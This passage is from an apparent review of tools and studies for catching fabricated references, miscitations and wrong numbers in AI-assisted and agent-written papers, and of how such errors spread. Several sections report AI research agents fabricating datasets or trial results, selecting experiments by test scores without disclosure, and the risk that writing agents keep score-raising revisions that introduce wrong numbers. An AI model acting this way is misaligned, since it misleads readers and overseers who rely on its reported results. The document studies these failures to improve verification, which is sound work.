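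CiteTracer also caught 99.8% of references in which the researchers had altered one detail. The older tool Hallucinator caught only about a quarter of these, although it caught 29 of 33 problem references in Badalova and Mayr's test. Many of the altered references had only a wrong year, venue or page number, and Hallucinator bases its result on title and author. Catch rates are therefore hard to interpret without a description of the errors in the test.

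Tests that include only known fabrications are even less informative. The checker in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) flagged 94 of 100 confirmed fabricated references from papers accepted at the NeurIPS 2025 conference. The test included no real references, so a program that flagged every reference would have scored 100.

### Why most flags are wrong

Fabricated citations are rare, so even a low false-alarm rate produces more false flags than true ones. Suppose that 0.27% of references are fabricated, which is Zhao and colleagues' estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025. A hypothetical tool catches 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 1% of real ones. Out of 100,000 references, it would flag these:

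| | Fabricated | Real |
|---|---|---|
| References | 270 | 99,730 |
| Flagged | 243 | 997 |

Only 243 of the 1,240 flags are right, or about one in five. In general, the share of flags that are right is

πs / (πs + (1 − π)f)

where π is the share of references that are fabricated, s is the catch rate and f is the false-alarm rate.

Catching more fabrications would barely raise the share of flags that are right. If the tool caught every one, the share would rise from 20% to 21%. Halving the false-alarm rate would raise it to 33%. For nine flags in ten to be right, the tool could wrongly flag only about one real reference in 3,700. The share also depends on how common fabricated references are. On SSRN, where Zhao and colleagues estimate that 1.91% of references are fabricated, 64% of the same tool's flags would be right.

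The tested tools have false-alarm rates above 1%. If 0.27% of references were fabricated and the tools performed as they did in testing, about one in 13 of CiteTracer's flags would be correct for BibTeX files and one in 26 for PDFs, compared with about one in 200 for RefChecker. Ordinary papers may be easier to check than the test material, because two thirds of the real references in the CiteTracer benchmark had deliberate changes such as abbreviated journal names or shortened author lists.

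A tool whose flags are mostly false can still save a lot of work. In the example, a person would look up 1,240 references instead of 100,000 and still find 90% of the fabrications. But an editor who rejected papers on the flags alone would do a lot of harm, because a paper with 45 references, all real, would have a 36% chance of at least one false flag.

Running a second tool on the flagged references would help if its mistakes were independent of the first tool's. If it also had the same error rates, 96% of the references flagged by both would be fabricated. But many tools search the same databases, so both would tend to flag the same real works that are missing from those databases.

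### An audit that measured its own mistakes

İlter's correction of the first version of his own paper shows how large the problem can be. The first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of citations in 50 survey papers on language models pointed to works that could not be found. A reader's question about the figures led to a re-examination, and İlter withdrew the result in November. The new estimate is 0.14%, or 13 fabricated references out of 9,012.

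The first program had read the references from PDFs. Where the PDF text had lost the space after a DOI, the program joined the DOI to the next word and then found that the combined identifier didn't exist. It also treated fragments of tables as references. İlter could match 731 of the 939 citations it flagged to an actual reference, and none of those 731 was fabricated. The program also extracted nothing from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabricated references.

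For the second audit, İlter took the references from the source files that authors upload to arXiv. The automatic steps verified 93% of them, and İlter reviewed 326 doubtful ones, mostly using the records the program had found. Nine of the 13 fabrications mixed details of real works with invented details. One had the correct arXiv identifier for a real paper called Self-Refine, so it led to a paper on the right subject, but it listed invented authors and added "with GPT-4" to the title.

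Such mixtures are hard to sort automatically. The first pass flagged only five of the 13 fabrications as suspicious and classed the other eight as partial matches. Comparing authors exposed just two of the nine mixtures. For five of the others, the title was so distorted that the search didn't find the real work, so there was no author list to compare. Author mismatches accounted for most of the fabrications detected in *Hallucination Detector*, but someone had already identified those 100 references as fabricated, so they may have been easier to detect.

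The new rate of 0.14% could be too low. The program accepted 8,645 references based on their titles or identifiers without comparing authors, so a real title with invented authors would have passed. Nobody checked İlter's verdicts independently, and an AI assistant helped prepare them. These weaknesses are small compared with the error in the first version, whose estimate was about 120 times as high.

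### Checking whether a source supports the sentence

To detect a miscitation, a program has to find the cited work, locate the relevant passage and compare it with the citing sentence. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) presents a tool that does this for whole manuscripts. It extracts each sentence that contains a citation, downloads the cited paper if a free copy exists, and uses a language model to pick out the relevant passages. The model then labels the sentence as supported, partially supported, not supported or lacking enough information to judge.

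The first obstacle to checking claims automatically is getting the full text of the cited papers. RefVerifier obtained it for 57.6% of 992 references, including 86% of those in computer science and physics but 35% of those in biomedicine. More than half of the missing papers had no free copy. In a test on eight manuscripts, RefVerifier's verdict agreed with a human annotator's 71% of the time. If that accuracy held for every paper it could download, it would give a correct verdict on about 41% of all references and about 25% of those in biomedicine.

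Even 71% may overstate how well the tool works, because most citations are sound. The annotator apparently judged 118 of the 145 citations to be supported. If so, a program that always answered "supported" would have scored 81%, though it would have caught no miscitations. RefVerifier's most common mistake was to call a supported sentence only partially supported, which creates work for a reviewer but doesn't hide an error.

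Citing sentences are also difficult to check because they often say more than the source needs to support. For example, a paper might say "Sleep loss impairs memory, so we tested nurses after night shifts", with a citation after "memory". A program checking the whole sentence will find nothing about nurses in the cited work and may report a miscitation. *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has a model first cut the sentence down to the part that the citation covers and restate it as a finding of the cited study. This improved the accuracy scores of all 18 classifiers tested, by 10–12% on average, mainly because the program then found better passages.

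Longer reasoning by the model helps less. Liu and colleagues gave models the relevant passage and compared their answers with and without a reasoning step. On a 100-point scale, reasoning raised the average score for naming the type of error by 13 points, but it raised the score for deciding whether there was an error at all, which is the decision a reviewer needs most, by only 1.4 points.

### Tracing a number to its source

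Statcheck and the GRIM test can show that a paper's numbers contradict each other, but they can miss a real value taken from the wrong experiment, because it may be consistent with the rest of the paper. Catching that error requires the result files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a claim-to-evidence checker for papers by research agents. It takes the paper's source text and the agent's working folder, extracts decimals, percentages and numbers in scientific notation, and applies three tests. It uses no language model, so the same files always give the same verdicts.

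The first test is a value match. A stored value u matches a printed number v with d decimal places if

|u − v| ≤ ½ × 10^−d

which means that u rounds to v. For percentages, the checker also tries 100 × u, so a stored 0.0804 matches a printed 8.04%.

The second test scores how well the context of the stored value fits the context of the printed one. For a number in a sentence, the context is the surrounding text, and for a number in a table it is the row label, column heading and caption. For a stored value, it is the file name and the labels attached to the value. The score is

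s = shared / √(total × claim)

where "shared" is the number of words that appear in both contexts, "total" is the number of different words in the two together, and "claim" is the number in the paper's context. If the paper's context has nine words, the file's has four and they share three, then s = 3/√(10 × 9), or 0.32. If they share only one, s is 0.10. The checker takes the best-scoring match and requires a score of at least 0.12. It ignores matches in bulk data, such as very long lists of numbers.

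The third test guards against coincidence. The checker changes the last digits of the printed number to make ten decoys. For 0.4583, these run from 0.4573 to 0.4593 in steps of 0.0002, leaving out 0.4583 itself. The checker then scores each decoy the same way, and the printed number passes only if it scores higher than all ten.

A number that passes all three tests is "certified". In one paper, the checker certified an entropy of 0.8749 because a file contained 0.87487 under the label "half_chain_entropy_bits". It rejected a result of 0.1000 in another passage. That value appeared 24 times in the agent's files, but the best match was a configuration setting that scored only 0.11.

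The value match alone accepts 87–95% of unsupported numbers, because most of them appear somewhere else in the agent's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared the rules on 211 hand-labelled numbers, of which 158 were traceable to the right result. They also tried values that they had altered to make them wrong:

| Rule | Numbers accepted | Traceable among them | Altered values accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
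| The value appears anywhere | 208 | 158 (76%) | 87% |
| The context score is also high enough | 103 | 95 (92%) | 19% |
| The number also beats every decoy | 85 | 78 (92%) | 1% |

The context score removes most of the misattributed numbers. The decoy test doesn't improve precision on the labelled numbers, but it helps catch invented values that match a stored result by chance.

The final precision of 78 in 85 has a 95% confidence interval of 84–97%. The researchers had fixed the rules before anyone labelled a number, so they couldn't have tuned them to this result. Coverage is much lower. The checker certifies only about 23% of the numbers in a typical paper from this benchmark. (It certified 85 of the 211 because the sample deliberately included extra certified numbers.)

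Most uncertified numbers in the two labelled samples were traceable, an estimated 57% in one and 72% in the other. The checker often fails to certify a traceable number when the sentence contains several results, because the extra words lower the score, or when a file holds a grid of similar values with similar labels. Certification does not show whether the experiment was sound.

A language model makes a useful second check. Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 the same context and candidate matches as the human annotators. It accepted 95% of the traceable numbers, but also 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. On 129 numbers not used to tune any of the methods, the model and the checker both accepted 52, of which 51 were traceable. The other was the only number they both wrongly accepted, out of six for the checker and 11 for the model. Their mistakes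 therefore don't seem to overlap much, though there were too few to rule out some overlap.

The checker is less reliable for comparing agents. On average it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but 8–17% in papers by the other seven agents. In the labelled samples, it certified about half of the traceable numbers both for Sol and for the other agents together, so Alfaqeeh and colleagues attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are. But they aimed to draw about 40% of each paper's sample from certified numbers, which would bring those shares closer even if the checker worked much better on some agents' files. Part of the gap could therefore come from some agents' files having clearer labels.

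### Recomputing each number

Searching for the source of a number is difficult because the checker has to guess which result the sentence describes. The agent that wrote the sentence should already have that information. Nguyen and Bagci's tool PaperAnchor therefore requires the agent to supply a few lines of Python, called a "recipe", that calculate each number it adds or changes from the raw data. For an accuracy of 70.4% on videos with 12 frames, the recipe would open the results file, select the 12-frame runs and calculate the share of correct answers. The agent also describes the calculation in one line.

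PaperAnchor runs the recipe and accepts the number if three conditions hold:

- The recipe's unrounded result rounds to the printed number.
- The recipe reads at least one data file, and every file it reads was there before the writing session and hasn't changed since. Written notes don't count, because they may be out of date.
- The recipe doesn't contain the printed number or round its own result.

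If the number in the paper is 84.8 but the recipe produces 81.8421, the agent receives both values, with instructions to confirm that the recipe matches the sentence and then correct the number without changing the recipe. The check doesn't use a language model. It took about a second or less on six of eight test papers and about 80 seconds on the slowest.

Nguyen and Bagci compared this method with others on the 122 agent-written numbers that their team had recomputed by hand, 16 of which were wrong.

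| Method | Errors caught, of 16 | Correct numbers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Search for a matching stored value | 3 | 8 |
| Recompute from the recipe | 14 | 27 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5, strict cutoff | 9 | 3 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5, loose cutoff | 12 | 10 |
| Recipe or loose audit | 16 | 31 |

The stored-value search did badly because agents often calculate new results that no file contains. Recomputation caught the most errors of any single method but also raised the most false alarms. In a breakdown of 24 false alarms, an agent could have fixed 14 during writing. Seven of these arose because the recipe had read a written note, four because the number had no recipe, and three because the recipe was unfinished.

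### Running the check without being asked

Nguyen and Bagci then tested when the check should run. They took 24 drafts, three from each of eight research repositories, in which every number with a recipe was correct, and planted up to six errors in each. Most of the errors made the paper's own method look 6–13% better, and the others changed a last digit. Claude Sonnet 5.5 then revised each draft in response to a review. They repeated this with seven arrangements, using the same drafts, errors and reviews each time, so each arrangement had 24 papers and 138 planted errors.

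| Arrangement | Planted errors left per paper | Agent turns per paper |
|---|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 | 7.1 |
| Check offered as a tool | 2.96 | 6.6 |
| Some edits refused at random, no check | 2.71 | 16.5 |
| Audit by Claude Opus 5.5 at the end | 0.12 | 14.0 |
| Automatic message after each edit | 0 | 8.7 |
| Edits blocked until the numbers pass | 0 | 19.9 |
| Numbers filled in from recipes | 0 | 7.8 |

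The drafts started with 5.75 planted errors on average, and the agent removed nearly half of them without any check. Offering the agent the check made almost no difference. When the check ran automatically, no planted errors remained. The random refusals, which tested whether having to try again is enough to make an agent more careful, removed few errors. Blocking edits worked no better than sending a message and took more than twice as many turns.

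The automatic check still worked when the prompt told Sonnet not to weaken the paper's main results. Sonnet went against the instruction and corrected all 96 errors that favoured the paper's own method. Other models responded differently to the optional check. Claude Haiku 5.5 left 0.83 errors per paper and Claude Opus 5.5 left none, though the Opus test covered only eight papers. Both took at least five times as many turns as Sonnet. The team didn't run these two models without a check, so their results may not be due to the optional check. With automatic messages, none of the three models left any planted errors.

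Sonnet also added fewer new numbers when it had to write recipes, 10–13 per paper compared with about 31 when there was no check. This reduces the number of possible errors (N in the formula for surviving errors), but Sonnet may also have left out some useful analyses.

The check's complete success on planted errors overstates how well it would work in ordinary use. Every planted error replaced a number that already had a correct recipe, so the check only had to detect a difference. Agents' own errors include wrong recipes, and recomputation missed two of the 16 errors in the natural sample. The developers also designed and ran the test, using one family of models in one coding tool. They wrote down their main comparisons in advance and published the code, which makes the study easier to repeat, but an independent test on new repositories would be more convincing.

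### Correct programs for the wrong quantity

PaperAnchor missed both errors because the recipe correctly calculated a quantity that was similar to the one in the sentence, but not the same. For the paper that reported 14 series instead of 12, for example, the recipe also counted the two variants separately. PaperAnchor compares the recipe's result with the printed number, but it cannot check whether the recipe fits the sentence.

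Such recipes may be more common than the two misses suggest. In eight of the 24 false alarms, the printed number was right and the recipe calculated something else. The mismatch was visible only because the agent had worked out the number separately. If PaperAnchor had filled in the numbers from those recipes, it would have printed eight wrong values and reported no problem. An agent that trusted the automatic message could also replace a correct number with the recipe's result. The placement study couldn't reveal this risk because all its recipes were correct at the start.

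Recomputation also can't detect bad raw data, such as the trial results that an agent made up in Fei and colleagues' study.

Nguyen and Bagci suggest comparing the agent's one-line description of each recipe with the sentence in the paper, but they haven't tested this. A model that does the comparison could be misled by the recipe. In an earlier audit, the auditing models could read the recipes, and a second audit without the recipes disagreed with 17 of the 40 errors reported. In about ten of those cases, the first auditor had accepted a recipe for a neighbouring quantity and marked a number as wrong because it didn't match that recipe.

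## What peer reviewers and AI reviewers catch

Peer reviewers usually receive the paper without the data behind its numbers. Most fabricated references get past arXiv's moderators and journals' reviewers. The best LLM reviewers find most planted errors in tests, but the scores they give hardly change when a paper's numbers are wrong. A model given only the paper did no better than chance at detecting faults such as selective reporting.

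### Fabricated references that get through

arXiv's moderators, with help from screening software, decide whether a manuscript is suitable for the site. They don't check reference lists systematically. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that the moderators had rejected and looked for fabricated references in them. By August 2025, the rate was about 2.2%, or 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references that authors submitted ended up on arXiv.

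Moderators stop a fabricated reference only when they reject the whole paper, and in most cases they probably reject it for other faults. If the ratio of 4.5 held throughout the period, the rejected manuscripts contained about 6% of all submitted references but 21% of the fabricated ones. Rejecting the same number of papers at random would therefore have stopped only about 6% of the fabricated references.

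Zhao and colleagues traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their journal versions in PubMed Central. An estimated 85.3% of the fabricated references remained in the published versions. Authors, reviewers or editors had removed the rest, but the data don't show which of them noticed the fabrications.

The share of fabricated references that survive both moderation and peer review can't be found by multiplying the two rates, which would give 67%. The rates describe different papers from different fields, and multiplying them would work only if the peer-review rate had been measured on what moderation let through.

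The two rates also count different things. The arXiv rate covers everything authors submitted and counts a rejected paper as a catch. The journal rate covers only preprints that a journal later published, so it leaves out any fabricated references that journals stopped by rejecting the paper. If half of the fabricated references in preprints were in papers that no journal accepted, only about 43% would appear in a journal, even though 85.3% of those in published papers survived.

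For most journals, prestige is a poor guide to whether the references are real. Zhao and colleagues divided the journals in PubMed Central into ten groups by scientific impact. The fabrication rate was markedly lower in the top group and markedly higher in the bottom one. In the groups between them, it varied from 0.11% to 0.24% with no steady trend. The top journals may check references more carefully, or they may attract authors who make fewer of these errors.

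### Wrong numbers barely change the score

Nguyen and Bagci tested how LLM reviewers respond to wrong numbers. They took 60 arXiv papers on machine learning and related fields that were too recent to be in the models' training data, and made four altered versions of each. One version had a single wrong number in its text and another had five, each contradicting the rest of the paper. A third left out the same five numbers, and the fourth had no experiments section or tables. Three Claude models reviewed the original and altered versions in separate sessions and scored each from 0 to 100, with 50 for a typical conference submission.

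The table gives the average fall in score compared with the original paper. The last column shows how far apart two reviews of the same unaltered paper were on average.

| Reviewer | One wrong number | Five wrong numbers | Five numbers missing | No experiments or tables | Gap between two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.2 | 2.6 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 4.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.0 | 1.6 | −0.3 | 2.5 | 3.8 |
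| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.6 | 3.3 | 1.1 | 6.3 | 2.0 |

When a paper had five wrong numbers, more than 90% of reviews quoted at least one of them. Nguyen and Bagci conclude that the reviewers see the errors but barely lower the score. However, a review counted even if it only repeated a wrong number in its summary, which weakens the evidence that reviewers see the errors. 6–14% of reviews of the original papers also happened to mention one of the same wrong values. But those papers didn't report these values as results, so the comparison can't show how often a reviewer copies a wrong number without noticing the error.

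The models can use such errors when they have a correct copy for comparison, which a real reviewer does not have. In a pilot test that showed them the original side by side with a version containing five wrong numbers, they preferred the original in 88–94% of cases.

The scores also responded weakly to much larger changes. Haiku gave papers almost the same score with and without their experiments. Nguyen and Bagci had planned to test whether wrong numbers lowered scores as much as missing ones, counting only reviewers whose scores fell by at least 10 points when all the evidence was removed. No reviewer met that condition, so the test was inconclusive by their own rule. Wrong numbers may therefore have lowered scores only slightly because the scores were insensitive to changes in general.

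This matters for writing agents that try to raise a paper's score by revising it, asking an LLM reviewer for a new score and keeping the revision unless the score drops. If Sonnet is the reviewer, one wrong number lowers the score by close to zero on average, while scores vary by several points from one review to the next. The agent would therefore keep a revision that introduces one wrong number about half the time. With five wrong numbers, it would still keep the revision more than a third of the time, assuming the variation is normally distributed.

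Choosing the best of several revisions is also a problem, because the chosen one may have scored highest by chance. In Nguyen and Bagci's own revision loop, an agent wrote three candidates in each of four rounds and kept the one with the highest score. The Haiku writer's score rose by about 6 points, but new reviews of its first and last drafts showed no reliable improvement.

Nguyen and Bagci found no consistent rise in the error rate per number, though they had expected agents to drift from the data in pursuit of a higher score. But correcting errors didn't raise the score either. In their test of automatic recomputation, the final papers scored 27.0 on average both when the agent had removed every planted error and when about three per paper remained. An agent may still correct a number because it is mentioned in the text of a review, but it has almost no reason to do so for the sake of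 the score.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

A review's score can be a poor guide to errors even if its comments are useful, so other researchers have tested the comments directly. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. Each altered copy contained up to four errors, which ranged from subtle to blatant and involved citations, numbers, mathematics or general matters such as a contradiction between the abstract and the text. A panel of three language models decided which errors each review had identified.

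These are the results for six of the twelve reviewers:

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, all errors | Astrophysics, citation errors | Machine learning, all errors | Machine learning, citation errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, short prompt | 11.9% | 4.4% | 11.1% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, short prompt | 36.7% | 9.3% | 43.9% | 13.3% |
| GPT-5.5, short prompt | 60.5% | 22.2% | 63.9% | 28.9% |
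| GPT-5.5, detailed prompt | 61.3% | 18.2% | 81.1% | 57.8% |
| Claude Code, detailed prompt | 61.0% | 26.7% | 73.3% | 60.0% |
| Skepthical | 70.6% | 46.7% | 76.7% | 53.3% |

The short prompt was one sentence asking for a referee report, and the three models' catch rates with it differed by about 50 percentage points. The detailed prompt told the reviewer what to check and how in 978 lines. With the same model and tools, it raised Claude Code's catch rate from 28.8% to 61.0% in astrophysics and from 34.4% to 73.3% in machine learning. In astrophysics, where the researchers examined the full records, Claude Code only read the paper and replied when given the short prompt, but wrote scripts to test the paper's calculations when given the detailed one. Two small open-weight models trained for reviewing caught less than 3% of the errors in either field. The formula for surviving errors therefore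 can't use a single catch rate for AI reviewers.

Citation errors were the hardest for most reviewers to catch. The planted ones included misquoted values and reversed conclusions from cited papers, which a reviewer can often detect only by reading the source. Zubeldia and colleagues' own tool, Skepthical, always downloads the cited papers it needs. Claude Code could also have downloaded them but never did in the astrophysics test. Offering Sonnet an optional number check likewise made almost no difference in Nguyen and Bagci's study.

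In machine learning, models with the detailed prompt caught about as many citation errors as Skepthical. Zubeldia and colleagues suggest that the models have better knowledge of this literature. Machine learning also had more errors that general knowledge of the field was enough to detect, such as a well-known method credited to the wrong paper (14 of 45 citation errors, compared with four of 45 in astrophysics).

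Skepthical's more complicated design may explain little of its overall lead in astrophysics. A shorter version of the detailed prompt raised GPT-5.5's catch rate to 68.9% in astrophysics and 76.1% in machine learning, both within two percentage points of Skepthical's.

For most reviewers, fewer than 10% of objections to the unaltered papers were clearly wrong. The leading models were wrong more often about the mathematics, where 30% of their objections were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Language models made most of these judgments, with some help from software. Humans checked only the detection results for one paper.

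Catch rates were much lower in an earlier test with harder errors. *FLAWS* (Xi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite passages in papers from a leading machine-learning conference so that one of each paper's main claims no longer held. Five models then listed up to ten suspicious passages in each of the 713 altered papers, in order of importance. GPT-5 did best, but its list included the error in only 39.1% of papers, and its top three passages included it in only 19.2%.

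The low rates partly reflect how Xi and colleagues chose the errors. They discarded errors that seemed too easy, including any that a model had written and could then find in a fresh session. These filters kept 39% of Gemini's errors and only 7% of GPT-5's. Some of the errors GPT-5 was searching for were therefore ones it had already missed. The models are also more than a year old, so 39.1% is a poor estimate of how many ordinary errors a current model would miss.

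### What people and models each miss

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) compared AI reviewers with human peer reviewers, which tests with planted errors don't do. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, they asked 45 scientists to rate 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from Nature and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and the rest from three AI agents, which could also read the supplementary files and any submitted code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. They also chose the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

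| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Criticisms that met all three standards |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human reviewer, but a larger share of their correct criticisms were significant. The study's rules may have helped them, because each agent could make at most five criticisms, which encouraged it to leave out minor ones. The journals' reviewers could make as many as they liked. The best human reviewers received 544 ratings that met all three standards, compared with 259 for GPT-5.2, so an author would have got about twice as many good criticisms from them. The scientists also agreed less about significance than about the other standards. Two scientists rating the same criticism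 agreed on how significant it was 60% of the time, and on whether it was correct 86% of the time.

About 26% of the AI criticisms had no counterpart in any human review of the same paper. The scientists judged 82% of these correct, and 48% met all three standards. Many of the strengths they described involved work that people tend to skip. For example, GPT-5.2 read the code for a paper that used neural networks to model electrons in solids. It found that the main equation and the written algorithm described the method differently, so a reader couldn't tell which version the researchers had run. The scientist who rated this criticism was impressed and said that checking code takes too long to do regularly. Others praised the AI reviewers for catching statistical problems, such as treating related measurements as independent.

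The three AI reviewers together raised only 46% of the points that human reviewers raised, and 59% of the human reviewers' points that met all three standards. Their most common weakness was misjudging what is normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle-physics paper from CERN for omitting details that outsiders would need to repeat the analysis, although CERN's research teams usually keep those details internal. The AI reviewers also often missed part of the paper. Claude Opus 4.5 criticised a study of air pollution in China for not correcting a known bias in climate models, but the paper gives an equation for that correction.

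Human reviewers also miss much of what their colleagues notice. A second person raised about 26% of the first person's points, and a single AI reviewer raised about 27%. But AI reviewers overlapped more with one another. When Kim and colleagues paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with 3% for two people. A second AI reviewer will therefore probably catch fewer of the errors the first missed than its catch rate when tested alone would suggest.

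### Faults that the paper doesn't reveal

Some faults can't be seen in a finished paper because they happened before anyone wrote it. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for such faults in two research agents, Agent Laboratory and version 2 of The AI Scientist. They invented a task, sorting strings of coloured shapes by a hidden rule, so that the agents couldn't have seen it during training.

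In some runs, researchers secretly made 20% of the test answers wrong, so a method that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 80%. The AI Scientist still reported 100% in two of these runs, although it hadn't looked at the answers in advance. In several runs with unusually high scores, it had used only part of the data or made up a dataset, and the papers sometimes didn't disclose this.

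The agents also chose which experiments to pursue or report partly by their test results, although researchers are supposed to keep test data aside until the end. Luo and colleagues gave The AI Scientist five finished experiments and swapped their test scores so that the experiment with the worst training results had the best test score. The system had never chosen that experiment before the swap, but chose it in 49% of trials afterward. A reader of the resulting paper would see one good result and could not know about the other four.

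Luo and colleagues then tested whether a language model could detect such faults. For each of four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the fault, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a description of the fault and rules for recognising it. The model judged each project first from the paper alone, then from the paper together with the agent's logs and code.

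| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing easy or unrepresentative benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage, meaning that test data got into training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best test results | 53.5% | 70.0% |

Given the logs and code, the model flagged 78% of the faulty projects and 30% of the sound ones. In practice, most papers probably would not have a given fault. If one in ten did, fewer than a quarter of the model's flags would be correct, so a person would still have to check each one.

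The accuracy figures also may not hold for ordinary projects. Data leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the agents' own work, so Luo and colleagues added them by hand and, for data leakage, edited the logs to match. These added errors may be easier to detect than natural ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small model even in 2025, and a current model would probably make better use of the logs. A better model would help less when given only the paper, because the paper often lacks the necessary information. For example, people found the repeated training runs in Epoch AI's test only because they could read the agents' transcripts.

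### When a second judge disagrees

Even when an AI judge has the code and logs, the verdict can depend on which model is used. Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried a second AI judge on 30 papers from the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. It passed 12 papers and the original judge passed six, but only five papers passed with both.

Human reviewers can disagree as much as the AI judges did. Kim and colleagues cite experiments at the NeurIPS conference in 2014 and 2021, in which two committees independently reviewed the same submissions. One committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. But the committees judged overall merit, on which experts can reasonably differ. The AI judges were all given the same written conditions, such as whether the numbers in a paper trace back to the logs, which should leave less room for opinion.

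A journal or laboratory that relied on one AI judge could therefore double its pass rate by switching to another, without any change in the papers. The comparison doesn't show which judge was more accurate. The second may have overlooked real faults in the seven extra papers, or the first may have applied the conditions too strictly. People would have to check the eight disputed papers against their code and logs to find out.

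## How errors spread after publication

A published error can reach later papers through copied reference lists, databases, review articles, and language models that train on the literature or search it. Researchers copied one another's citation errors decades before language models could write. Papers and chatbots have since repeated errors from earlier publications, but nobody has yet shown that such errors make later models worse in general.

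### Copied misprints

The clearest early evidence of copied references comes from misprints. In *Read before you cite!*, a study from the early 2000s, Simkin and Roychowdhury examined about 4,300 citations of a 1973 physics paper and found 196 misprinted citations but only 45 different misprints, one of which appeared 78 times. A four-digit page number can be misprinted in thousands of ways, so two people will rarely make the same mistake by chance. Most of the repeats must come from people who copied the reference from another paper.

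If each distinct misprint had one originator, the other 151 misprinted citations (77%) were copies. Some originators were probably copying too, so Simkin and Roychowdhury built a model. In the model, each new author finds the reference in an earlier paper. With probability R, the author takes the details from the original or another trusted source, and otherwise copies what the earlier paper printed. Either way, there is a small chance of a new misprint. The counts fit an R of about 22%, or 17% after a correction for the early years, when there were few misprints to copy. *Stochastic modeling of citation slips* extended the work to twelve well-known papers and concluded that authors copy 70–90% of citations from other papers' reference lists.

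Critics pointed out that some slips, such as swapping two digits, are much more likely than others. But even if one misprint in 50 took a particular form, that form would appear about four times among 196, not 78. Authors who repeat their own misprints affect the results more. Counting each author's repeated misprint only once leaves 157 misprints and raises the simplest estimate of R from 23% to 29%. The citation database also added errors. When Simkin and Roychowdhury checked 88 of the misprints against the citing articles, 16 of the references were correct in print. Copying a reference also doesn't prove that the author never read the work, although they think that is the most natural explanation.

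### How one error becomes ten

A simple branching model shows how far copying can carry an error. Suppose that authors copy each wrong entry m times on average, and that other authors copy each of those copies m times in turn. One error leads to m copies, then m² copies of copies, and so on. If m is below 1, the expected total, including the original, is

1 + m + m² + … = 1/(1 − m)

The total is 2 at m = 0.5 and 10 at m = 0.9. If m is 1 or more, the total has no limit, and the error keeps spreading until authors stop citing the work.

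In this model, the share of wrong entries that are copies is also m. For the 1973 physics paper, that share was 77%, so each original misprint appeared about 4.4 times on average, counting copies. The spread was very uneven, with one misprint appearing 78 times and the other 44 averaging only 2.7 times each. An auditor could estimate m for fabricated references in the same way, by counting the distinct titles.

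It helps to split m into three factors:

m = v · q · s

Here v is the average number of later authors who find the reference through a given entry, q is the share of those authors who copy it without checking, and s is the share of copies that survive review. For a hypothetical error with v = 1.25, q = 0.8 and s = 0.9, m is 0.9 and the total is 10. If reviewers caught 20% of the copies instead of 10%, m would fall to 0.8 and the total to 5. A weak check can therefore prevent many errors when m is close to 1. At m = 0.5, the same improvement in review would only reduce the total from 2 to 1.8.

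Many people see an error in a prominent review, and a quick correction reduces that number. People who see a fabricated reference are probably less likely to copy it than people who see a misprinted one. An author who looks up a misprinted reference will usually still find the work, but one who looks up a fabricated reference finds nothing and has a reason to drop it. Language models could make copying more or less likely. A research agent that opens every source would be less likely to copy an error, while one that takes references from the papers it retrieves would be more likely to.

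Errors also take time to spread. At m = 0.9, about half of the ten errors have yet to appear after six rounds of copying. Journals take months to publish a paper, so references that models invented in 2024 have been through only a few rounds so far.

### How a claim changes as it spreads

Claims often change with each citation, whereas the branching model assumes that an error stays the same. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced the belief that β amyloid, a protein known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in and damages the muscle fibres of patients with the muscle disease inclusion body myositis. He collected 242 papers that discussed this belief and the 675 citations between them.

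Four of the papers, all from one laboratory, had data that supported the belief, and six had data that weakened or refuted it. The four supporting papers received 94% of the citations to these data. The other six included reports from three independent laboratories on 35 patients, 28 of whom had no affected fibres. The remaining seven patients each had at most five affected fibres, in samples that typically contain thousands of fibres.

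Greenberg found several ways in which citations had strengthened the belief:

- Most support passed through papers with no data of their own. He counted citation paths, the chains that lead from one paper to another, and 63% of them ran through a single review article.
- Three papers cited a study as confirmation even though it had found no β amyloid in three of five patients.
- One paper suggested that certain deposits "may represent early changes" of the disease. Later papers cited it for the statement that the deposits come first.
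- Of 37 citations for that claim about timing, nine led to papers that didn't discuss timing at all.

Counting citation paths overstates how much the belief grew. A new citation adds a path to every paper further down the chain, so supportive paths grew 777-fold between 1996 and 2007 while supportive citations grew sevenfold. Greenberg also studied only one belief in a small field.

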